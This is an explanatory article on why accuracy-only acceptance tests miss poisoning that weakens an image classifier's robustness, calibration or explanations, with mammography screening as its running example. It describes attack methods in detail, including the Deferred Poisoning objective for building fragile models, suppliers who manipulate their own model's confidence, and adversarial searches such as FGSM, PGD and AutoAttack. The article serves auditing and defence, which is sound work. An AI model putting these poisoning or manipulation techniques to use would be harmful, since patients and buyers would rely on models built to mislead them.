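# Why accuracy-only audits miss poisoning of a model's robustness, calibration and explanations

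## What an accuracy test checks and what poisoning can change

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data, the examples it learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Most research on poisoning is about models that give wrong answers. A smaller and newer body of work is about models that answer ordinary test questions about as well as unpoisoned ones but are fragile, wrongly confident or misleading in their explanations. A buyer who checks only a model's accuracy can accept such a model without noticing the problem.

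### From training data to acceptance test

Breast-cancer screening is a concrete example because hospitals already buy image classifiers for it. An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "normal" or "suspicious". Its supplier collects images with known labels and runs a training program, which adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the model's labels mostly match the known ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested Transpara, mammography software trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers.

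The supplier keeps some labelled images out of training and tests the finished model on them. The model's clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered images that it labels correctly. The buyer sees this score, or a similar one, in the sales material.

A careful buyer then runs an acceptance test, which the delivered model must pass before the buyer takes it over. Pilot testing in radiology departments is similar. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a basic purpose of the pilot is to check whether the tool keeps its reported accuracy on the hospital's own cases, since performance can drop when local scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. In *ESR Essentials*, a practical guide to AI metrics for European radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) also tell hospitals to validate a product on data independent of its development,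 even when it carries the CE mark that European law requires.

Few radiologists would settle for raw accuracy in cancer screening. About 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, so a program that called every examination normal would be right 99.4% of the time. Klontzas and colleagues therefore recommend, among other measures, sensitivity (the share of cancers the model finds), specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably the model scores a cancer higher than a healthy case. These measures deal with rare disease but do little against a tamperer who leaves the model's labels on unaltered images unchanged. Sensitivity and specificity count only right and wrong labels on those images, and the area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores. If someone pushed every score towards 0 or 1 without changing that order,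 the area would stay the same. An accuracy-only audit, which accepts or rejects a model on clean accuracy alone, is weaker still, because it shows only how often the labels are right at the tested points.

### What users rely on afterwards

Once the software is in use, people rely on more than its labels. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed a program called Vara MG at 12 German screening sites. The program adds a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist to examinations that it scores as highly unsuspicious. If a radiologist clears an examination that the program scores as highly suspicious, its safety net shows an alert with the suspect region marked on the image, and the radiologist has to reconsider.

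The program tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists who used it spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. Lehnen and colleagues write that Transpara's risk score had a larger role in the Swedish MASAI trial, where it determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

A property other than clean accuracy that users rely on is a secondary property. Three of them matter here.

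Robustness means that the label stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter. A robust mammography classifier gives the same label even if the patient moved slightly or the scanner added noise. The label should also stay the same under an adversarial perturbation, a small change that someone has computed to make the model err.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. If a service announces a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. A classifier typically computes a probability for every possible label, and the largest of these is its confidence. Suppose a hospital sends every case with confidence under 90% to a second radiologist. If tampering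 makes the model report 99% confidence on every case, none will get a second review, even though the labels are unchanged. Tampering that lowers confidence instead would send the second radiologist many cases that don't need review.

An explanation is an account of why a model gave its output. For example, a bank might explain a refused loan by citing the applicant's short employment history, and the applicant will act on that explanation. Explanations of machine-learning models are usually attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. In the additive version that Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe in their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, the scores sum to the model's output. A loan score of 0.7 might split into 0.5 for income, 0.3 for repayment history and −0.1 for short employment. For an image, the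 features are pixels, and the reviewer sees the scores as a heat map. A map that highlights the tumour reassures the reviewer, even if the model actually responded to a scanner mark in the corner.

Buyers seldom get figures on a model's robustness, calibration or explanations. Klontzas and colleagues call calibration and explainability metrics crucial but say that few imaging applications use them. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that most radiology benchmarks measure how well a model separates sick from healthy and ignore calibration. It also calls for routine tests of robustness to motion and noise. Only 12 of the 169 studies in the review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* had assessed calibration. Most of the properties that an attacker could damage without changing accuracy therefore go unmeasured.

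### Three attackers

Who tampered with a model's training matters a great deal to a buyer, because it determines what that person could alter and whether the supplier is also a victim. Papers on poisoning often treat all such tampering as one problem.

*Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an outside attacker who has access to the entire training set but does not know the model's structure, never sees its outputs and does not interfere with training. The attacker changes each image too slightly for a person to notice and leaves the labels correct. Unaware of the poisoning, the supplier trains as usual, sees normal validation results and passes the model on. The damage appears when the model is in use and fog, rain, a change of light or a small deliberate perturbation causes it to mislabel an image.

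Access to every training image is a strong assumption. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as control over only a subset of the training data. It warns that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use, but it also considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. Its documented cases include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016, and mass emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. None of the documented attacks targeted a secondary property. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because an operator who watches only accuracy would be unlikely to notice one.

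Federated learning lets several hospitals train a classifier together without sharing patients' images. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it further on its own images and returns only the resulting changes, called updates, which the server combines into the next version. In update poisoning, one participant corrupts the updates it contributes.

Lee and colleagues describe an attacker that fully controls its own devices, including the local data, the local copy of the model and the training settings. It cannot influence the server or honest participants, and attackers make up less than half of the group. Here the attack deceives the server's operator and the other hospitals, and through them whoever buys the result. Inspecting images would not help much, because no one holds them all in one place. The attacker also need not have altered any, since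 the attack works through two settings of the training procedure.

**A supplier that manipulates its own model.** Owner manipulation is tampering by the party that trains and supplies the model. This party controls everything from the data to the finished weights, so it has no need to poison anything in the ordinary sense. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to keep certain applicants away without refusing them. The lender trains its model to have low confidence on these applicants while still predicting the correct label for them. The model then abstains, which sends the applicants to a slow and demanding review that many will give up on, while regulators see few refusals and good accuracy.

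In that example, the lender itself uses the model, and the regulator and the applicants are deceived. When a supplier sells the model, the buyer is deceived too. Baniecki and Biecek describe similar attacks on explanations, in which someone who controls a model retrains it so that its explanations change across a whole dataset while its predictions stay nearly the same.

A supplier fooled by an outsider has every reason to open its records and help find the fault, but a supplier that did the tampering will hand over records that show nothing. Its own test results are also weak evidence, so the buyer needs a reference set, meaning labelled data that the auditor controls and the supplier has not influenced. Standard terminology does not clearly separate these two cases. NIST's category of "model poisoning" covers both malicious participants in federated learning and suppliers who insert malicious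 code into a model.

### Attacks that lower accuracy, and backdoors

Poisoning a model's robustness, calibration or explanations differs from two better-known kinds of poisoning. In the first, the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that developers can usually detect it by monitoring standard metrics such as accuracy, which fall sharply.

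The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines availability attacks as those that reduce a model's overall utility and gives "accuracy or calibration" as examples. Accuracy monitoring can miss attacks on calibration, because NIST's reassurance about detecting availability attacks depends on a large drop in the monitored metrics, and an attack on calibration need not cause a large drop in accuracy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses a narrower and safer definition, reserving "untargeted" for attacks that aim to degrade accuracy.

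The second kind is the backdoor. The attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, a pattern in the input such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Any image with the patch gets the attacker's label, and all others get their normal one, so backdoors also pass an accuracy-only audit. But the harm is usually still a wrong label, and somebody has to put the trigger into the input. The damage that He and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone to add a trigger, since bad weather is enough to cause it. The lender's model doesn't need an added pattern either, because it responds to ordinary applicants as they are.

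The boundary is not perfectly clean. Baniecki and Biecek also list backdoors whose trigger changes only the explanation, not the label. Attacks on secondary properties differ from the rest in what they damage, whether or not they use a trigger.

### What an auditor is allowed to see

The checks a buyer can run depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access gives them some internal information, and white-box access lets them inspect the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the model was developed, such as documentation, code and training data.

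The terms "black-box" and "grey-box" are ambiguous in contracts. Casper and colleagues count a model's probabilities as grey-box information, whereas NIST classifies attacks that use confidence scores as black-box. A supplier who promises "black-box access" could therefore mean access with or without probabilities, and an auditor can measure calibration only with them. It is safer for the contract to state what the auditor will receive.

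| The auditor receives | Checks this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Clean accuracy; accuracy on noisy images; searches for small changes that flip a label; certification by a vote over many noisy copies of an image |
| Confidence scores as well | Calibration; searches that use the scores as a guide; attributions computed by varying the input and recording how the score moves |
| Gradients and weights as well | Stronger attacks; gradient-based attributions; formal proofs about small models |
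| Training data as well | Searches for altered examples; training a comparison model on vetted data |

The gradient measures how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, so an auditor who has it can compute a damaging perturbation directly. Finding one by trial and error is slower but still feasible. According to NIST, recent methods that rely only on queries typically need fewer than 1,000 of them. Labels alone therefore allow a fair amount of robustness testing. But an auditor can't measure calibration if the supplier withholds the scores, however many queries they run, and explanations are hard to check without at least the scores.

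*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That holds when the buyer runs the delivered copy on its own machines. But a dishonest supplier that answers the queries from a remote server could make up the confidence scores, which is why Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof to their audit.

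Training data is the hardest to get. Even white-box access typically leaves it out, according to the same paper on transparency. Transpara's detailed training data are proprietary, and in federated learning there may be no complete set to hand over. *Access Denied* (2025) notes that outside auditors rarely get the broad access to a system and its organisation that the most comprehensive audits require. Most buyers will have to work with the delivered model, whatever scores it returns and their own reference set.

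## Why two models with equal accuracy can behave differently

An auditor who receives nothing but labels can still compute clean accuracy, and many audits stop there. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write the accuracy of a model f on N held-out examples as

Acc(f) = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is a test input, yᵢ is its correct label and f(xᵢ) is the label the model assigns. The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise.

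Accuracy depends only on whether the model's top-scoring label for each test input is correct. A label that wins by 51% to 49% counts as much as one that wins by 99.9% to 0.1%, although calibration depends on those probabilities. Robustness depends on how the model handles inputs close to the tested ones, but these don't affect accuracy if they are outside the test set. Explanations depend on which features the model used, but a correct label counts the same whichever features led to it.

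### Two models that agree on every test image

Suppose a simple screening classifier receives two numbers for each image: the brightness of a suspect region and the strength of a faint mark left by the scanner. In the available data, every input has the form (s, 0.01s), where s is +1 or −1, so the only inputs are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01). The correct label is +1 for "suspicious" or −1 for "normal", and it equals s 90% of the time. The other 10% is noise that no model could predict from these inputs.

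Both models multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and label the image "suspicious" if the total is positive. Model A has weights (c, 0), where c is positive, so it uses only the brightness, while Model B has weights (0, 100c) and uses only the mark. Their scores are equal on every image in the data, because c × s = 100c × 0.01s. The two models therefore give the same labels with the same confidence, and both are right 90% of the time. Their sensitivity, specificity and area under the ROC curve also match. Collecting more images from the same source would not distinguish them, because each new image would be one of the same two inputs.

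The two models behave differently once inputs move away from the data. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its label switches, which here are the points where the score is zero. For a model with weights w, the distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. This distance is c/c = 1 for model A and c/(100c) = 0.01 for model B. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.02 can make all of model B's correct labels wrong, while model A keeps its 90% accuracy. Even without an attacker, if a worn scanner adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both features, model B switches its label on about 16% of images and its accuracy falls to about 77%. Model A's accuracy does not change, because its boundary is a hundred standard deviations away.

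The explanations differ as well. A common way to compute attributions for a model this simple is to multiply each weight by its feature's value. For a suspicious-looking image, model A attributes c to brightness and 0 to the mark, while model B attributes 0 to brightness and c to the mark. A radiologist who saw both would have good reason to reject model B.

One of the two models is enough to show that calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. A standard way to turn a score z for the chosen label into a confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With c = ln 9, or about 2.2, the confidence is 0.90 on every image. The model is right on 90% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Tripling c changes no score's sign, so every label stays the same and accuracy is still 90%, but the confidence rises to 729/730, or about 0.999. This raises the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0 to about 0.099. ECE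 is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

Tripling c multiplies the score and the length of the weight vector by the same factor, so the decision boundary does not move. Accuracy and robustness tests would therefore both miss the change. The attribution also still falls on the same feature, so a buyer who cares about confidence has to measure it separately.

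An auditor could tell model A from model B by testing a single input that would never appear in ordinary data. Model A labels the input (1, −0.02) "suspicious", while model B labels it "normal". The auditor needs only the models' labels for this test, but must be able to choose the inputs.

### What an average can hide

Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide even wrong labels when they are concentrated in one class. If a test set has ten equally common classes and accuracy on one of them drops from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy drops only from 90% to 87%.

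*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) builds an attack around this effect. Dahme trained a network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. When 48 truck clips (0.5% of the dataset) were relabelled as cars, the resulting models classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% with and without the attack. Dahme also states that, in general, if a model fails completely on one class, overall accuracy can fall by at most β, that class's share of the training data. Dahme concludes that monitoring overall accuracy is provably insufficient to protect rare classes, whatever the model or attack method.

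The arithmetic behind the bound is sound, but the bound holds only if the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set and the attack leaves the other classes unharmed. On a test set with equal numbers of all six vehicles, accuracy would fall by up to 16.7 points if the model failed on every truck. If the attack also made the model worse at recognising buses, the loss could exceed β even with the original mix, so "whatever the attack method" is too strong. A small loss also escapes notice only if accuracy normally varies by at least as much. Dahme puts the expected loss at about 2.9 points and says this is below the variation between training runs, but gives no measurement of that variation.

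The experiment is weaker evidence than the bound. Dahme calculates that misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by almost 3 points, yet the measured accuracy did not fall. One possible reason is that the unpoisoned model already recognised few trucks. Labelling every clip a car would give 84.4% accuracy, only about 3 points below Dahme's network, and Dahme does not report the clean model's accuracy on trucks. The figures for the highest poisoning rate are also inconsistent, because they include 192 relabelled trucks when the training set contained only about 182.

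Reporting accuracy separately for each class takes little effort and is worth asking for in any acceptance test. Dahme lists it among the controls that would catch the relabelling. However, it does not distinguish model A from model B. If the two kinds of input are equally common, both models score 90% on images labelled "suspicious" and 90% on those labelled "normal".

A model's average score can improve while the model fails on more classes. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) reports an example from image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture. Further training raised the average score, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, from 15.0 to 20.8, while the number of classes scoring below 1% rose from 12 to 39.

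Gains and losses on individual items also cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons involving language models compressed to make them cheaper to run. The median share of changed answers was about five times the median net change in accuracy. A buyer who accepts an updated model because its accuracy moved by only one point may be accepting different answers on far more than 1% of items.

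### How precisely a test can measure accuracy

A test set is a sample, so measured accuracy varies by chance. If a model's true accuracy is p and the N test items are independent, the usual 95% margin is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

*DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about CT scans, uses this formula for its own results. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 test items and 2.6 with 500. A hospital that measures 88% on 500 images therefore has no good evidence that the supplier's advertised 90% is wrong. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 14,000 labelled images.

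Small samples make the averaging problem worse. If accuracy on one of ten classes falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by 2 points, which is within the margin of error of a 500-image test. Scoring the classes separately would reveal the 20-point fall more clearly, but each class has only 50 images and a margin of roughly 8 points, so smaller falls would still be hard to tell from chance.

Even these margins can be too narrow when a test set includes several images of one patient, because a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. When *DeepTumorVQA* resampled whole scans instead of single questions, its margins became about 1.3 times as wide. The formula is also unreliable for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are more reliable at that size.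 The classes above have only 50 images each, so the figure of "roughly 8 points" is itself imprecise.

Models A and B would both score 90% even on an infinite test set. A buyer who pays for more test data can therefore reduce the sampling error as far as they like and still be unable to distinguish the models by accuracy.

### Honest training runs already differ

The data fit models A and B equally well, so the way training proceeds determines which one results. Training normally starts from random weights and adjusts them in steps. In the two-feature example, these steps can move the weights only along the direction (1, 0.01), because both inputs lie on that line. Starting from zero weights, training ends very close to model A. If the weight on the scanner mark starts at 5, it barely changes, and training ends at weights of about (2.1, 5.0) unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights.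 The scores on the data are the same in both cases, but the boundary is now only 0.4 from the inputs, so an arbitrary starting value has cut the model's robustness by more than half without affecting its accuracy.

Large models show the same pattern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) summarises how the team tested for this. They trained several copies of a model on the same data, usually changing only the random starting weights, and checked that the copies did about equally well on the normal test. They then ran a "stress test" on each copy, chosen for each application to measure a property that mattered in practice but that test accuracy did not measure.

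D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with different random starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between copies. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Copies of a model that assesses photographs of the retina had similar calibration curves for the camera types seen in training, but the curves diverged for a new camera type. Random starting weights also affected how strongly language models responded to gender, and how much models that predict clinical risk depended on physicians' behaviour. The researchers think their method understates the problem, which seems right because real development teams vary much more than the starting weights.

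Calibration can also shift when developers change the amount of training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked models for satellite imagery after training them on 1% and on 75% of the available examples. The two accuracy rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation), but the correlation for calibration was only 0.28. If a supplier retrains a product on more data, a good calibration result for the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

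The largest gap between accuracy and robustness comes from a small experiment in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Le and Cao trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which fixes all the random choices in training. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that no change to the image below a set size could alter the label. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

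The study's design probably widens this contrast. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% on the test set, which made the accuracies similar. They also limited verification to five minutes per image, so an image may lack a proof only because time ran out. They chose the size of the allowed change so that some networks would pass and others fail, and the 28.9 points is the highest figure among the sizes they tried. Still, the networks' results on two halves of the digit images correlated at 96.6% or more, so the differences were not just due to the choice of images. For a second task, spotting frost in photographs of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, perhaps partly because each half had only 50 images.

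*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compared two copies of a speech-recognition model with nearly identical validation accuracy. One copy had 5.21 times as many input alterations that changed the label it assigned. Four recordings accounted for this difference, and the same copy had more recordings that it labelled correctly under every alteration tested. Which copy looks more robust therefore depends on whether one counts harmful alterations or recordings that withstand them all, and a single average for robustness can hide local failures just as average accuracy can.

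To compare explanations, Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks under each of several conditions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was about 86% with a standard deviation of at most half a point. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the similarly accurate networks gave different labels, though one network with a different label among as many as 100 was enough for an image to count. Even when two networks gave an image the same label, their attributions often ranked different features highest. On tables of numerical data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap in top-ranked features most. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions do not prove that two networks work differently inside, partly because attribution methods can disagree about a single network.

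The type of model also matters. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which covers 24 datasets, the feature rankings of different linear models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another, but only 0.39 to 0.47 with those of models built from decision trees. If a supplier switches from one type to the other at equal accuracy, customers may start receiving quite different reasons for the same decisions.

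### From chance to deliberate choice

Many different models can be equally accurate, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define a Rashomon set as all the models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best, typically 1–3% in accuracy. They point out that developers routinely produce such sets by trying different settings and random seeds. They also show that an attack that defeats one member often leaves another accurate, so models with similar accuracy can have different weaknesses.

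A dishonest supplier could exploit this without poisoning anything, by training 50 copies of a model normally and delivering the most fragile one. Developers can also train for such differences directly. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models to perform alike on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The method is meant to diagnose underspecified tasks, but a supplier could use the same approach to build a model that passes an accuracy test and fails elsewhere.

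A model that does badly on a stress test may have been tampered with, or may just have had an unlucky random seed. To judge which is more likely, an auditor needs to know how much untampered models vary. The auditor can estimate this, for example, by testing reference models, which are comparable models trained on trusted data.

Real attacks may still reduce accuracy. Model B loses none because the scanner mark carries exactly the same information as the brightness. Real features overlap only in part, so a model that someone has pushed towards fragile features may lose some accuracy. An outside attacker also has less control over the result than a supplier does. Researchers have to measure how much a particular attack reduces accuracy. At Dahme's highest poisoning rate, the loss was 1.2 points, which a buyer with 500 test clips could not have told from chance.

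## Measuring accuracy under attack and under noise

The Deferred Poisoning Attack, which He and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, is the most direct published attempt to produce a model like B. Their results show how much fragility an accuracy test can miss, but also that the attack often lowers accuracy enough for a careful buyer to notice.

### How altered images produce a fragile model

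Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attack keeps the loss low at each image but makes it rise steeply around the image. The attacker adds a small change δ to each training image x, which gives an altered image x̂ = x + δ, and chooses the changes to minimise

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x̂), y) − Q(f(x̂), y)

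No pixel may change by more than a set amount, usually 3/255, or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The two L terms are the losses on the original and altered images, and keeping them low keeps both labels correct. Q measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. Q has a minus sign, so minimising the expression makes the curvature large. Q is tr(HᵀH), the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian H, which is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels.

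The attacker trains a stand-in model on the original and altered images together, then freezes it and adjusts the changes δ to raise the curvature while keeping the loss low. After repeating these two steps many times, the attacker discards the stand-in and leaves the altered images for the supplier to train on. The stand-in used by He and colleagues was a network called VGG16, and the damage carried over to networks of other designs.

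Curvature matters because of how the loss behaves after a small change h to the image:

l(x + h) ≈ l(x) + ∇l(x)·h + ½ hᵀHh

When the model has learned an image well, the slope ∇l at that image is close to zero, so the last term dominates. In the most sharply curved direction, that term equals ½σ‖h‖², where σ is the largest curvature. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95%, a loss of about 0.05. If σ is 10, a change of length 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.05, and the probability falls to about 90%. If σ is 400, the same change raises the loss by 2, the probability falls to about 13% and the label flips. Both classifiers label the original image correctly, so an accuracy test gives the same result for both.

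This reasoning doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. The approximation holds only for small changes, and the attacker controls the stand-in's curvature at the training images, not the curvature of the supplier's model at new images. Experiments are needed to test whether the fragility carries over.

The experiments mostly assume that the attacker can alter the whole training set. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, He and colleagues also tested altering only part of CIFAR-10. With 20% of the images altered, VGG16 hardly changed, and two of the three fragility measures improved slightly. With 40% altered, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.87, but the smallest label-changing perturbations that the DeepFool attack found shrank by 39% on average. A buyer with 500 test images could not have distinguished that drop in accuracy from chance. The partial attack is therefore harder to detect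 than the full one, though an outsider would still need unusual access to alter 40% of a supplier's images.

### What the attack costs in accuracy

He and colleagues trained three networks on each of three datasets: TinyImageNet (a reduced version of the ImageNet photographs), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The DeepFool score below is the average size of the smallest perturbation DeepFool found that changes the model's label for an image, as a percentage of the size of the image. A lower score means a more fragile model.

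| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned → poisoned | DeepFool score, unpoisoned → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 1.21 → 0.45 |
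| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 5.39 → 1.10 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 2.57 → 1.24 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 2.48 → 1.16 |

The paper describes the accuracies as almost the same, which is true only of TinyImageNet. On that dataset, poisoning reduced the perturbation needed to change the label to about a third of its size and lowered accuracy by at most one point. On the other two datasets accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points, and anyone who knew what an unpoisoned model should score would notice a fall of 14.

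Many buyers have no such baseline, but for CIFAR-10 they could use published scores because the dataset is so widely used. Even the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models were weak, since other researchers had trained a network to 95% accuracy on that dataset by 2018. He and colleagues also do not report how many times they trained each network, so differences of a point could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the threefold drop in the DeepFool score on all three TinyImageNet networks.

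### Four ways to search for a damaging change

An auditor measures robust accuracy with an attack, a program that searches for small input changes that make the model err. A successful attack produces an input that proves the weakness, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. Ruling out every such change within some distance requires a certified radius, which an attack cannot provide.

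**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method is the simplest search. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined its perturbation as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the loss. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On the scanner example, with ε = 0.02, FGSM lowers the mark in a suspicious image from 0.01 to −0.01, and model B's label flips. Against model A it lowers the brightness from 1 to 0.98, which changes nothing. In a real image, thousands of tiny shifts add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, its score moves by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel changes by more than ε.

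**PGD.** One large step can miss the target if the loss is curved. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size α instead:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Π moves the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. Auditors usually repeat the search from several random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found very similar final losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

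**DeepFool.** An auditor using FGSM or PGD normally fixes the size of the change and counts how many labels stay the same. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead estimates the smallest change that flips each image's label. For a linear two-label model, the shortest route to the decision boundary is exactly r = −f(x)w/‖w‖². In the scanner example, its length is the same boundary distance as before. For a curved model, DeepFool replaces the boundary with a straight approximation, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it steps to the nearest of the approximate boundaries.

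DeepFool comes much closer than FGSM to finding the smallest input change that alters a model's prediction, though it is not guaranteed to find it. FGSM's estimate of that change was about five times as large as DeepFool's on a CIFAR-10 network and about 25 times as large on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. An auditor who relied on FGSM would therefore think these models are far more robust than they are.

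**AutoAttack.** In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the loss it usually maximises. They built a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point found so far. AutoAttack runs this version with two different losses, then an attack that looks for minimal changes to the image, and then one that makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 points.

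By 2026 AutoAttack was a standard benchmark tool, but auditors still have to check the software they run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks, each scored by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An auditor can catch such a problem by first running the tool on a public model whose robust accuracy is known.

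More recent work also moves away from testing at a single size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several attacks that each look for the minimum perturbation, and keep the smallest change that any of them finds for each image. From these they draw a curve:

ρ(ε) = the share of test images whose smallest known label-changing perturbation is larger than ε

One set of searches thus gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size. The choice of size matters because two models' robust-accuracy curves can cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the usual size, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking for perturbations measured by overall length. On 12 of 13 models held back for testing, their smallest combination matched or beat AutoAttack for these perturbations. But all their models had been trained for robustness,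 so the study does not show how well the method works on the ordinary models that most buyers receive.

### Choosing a size at which models differ

CIFAR-10 models are usually tested with adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. Ordinarily trained models tend to score close to zero at that size, whether or not someone has poisoned them. The test is so hard that it cannot distinguish a sound model from a poisoned one, which is known as a floor effect. An auditor who sees 0% accuracy may correctly conclude that the model is dangerously fragile, but the score is not evidence of tampering.

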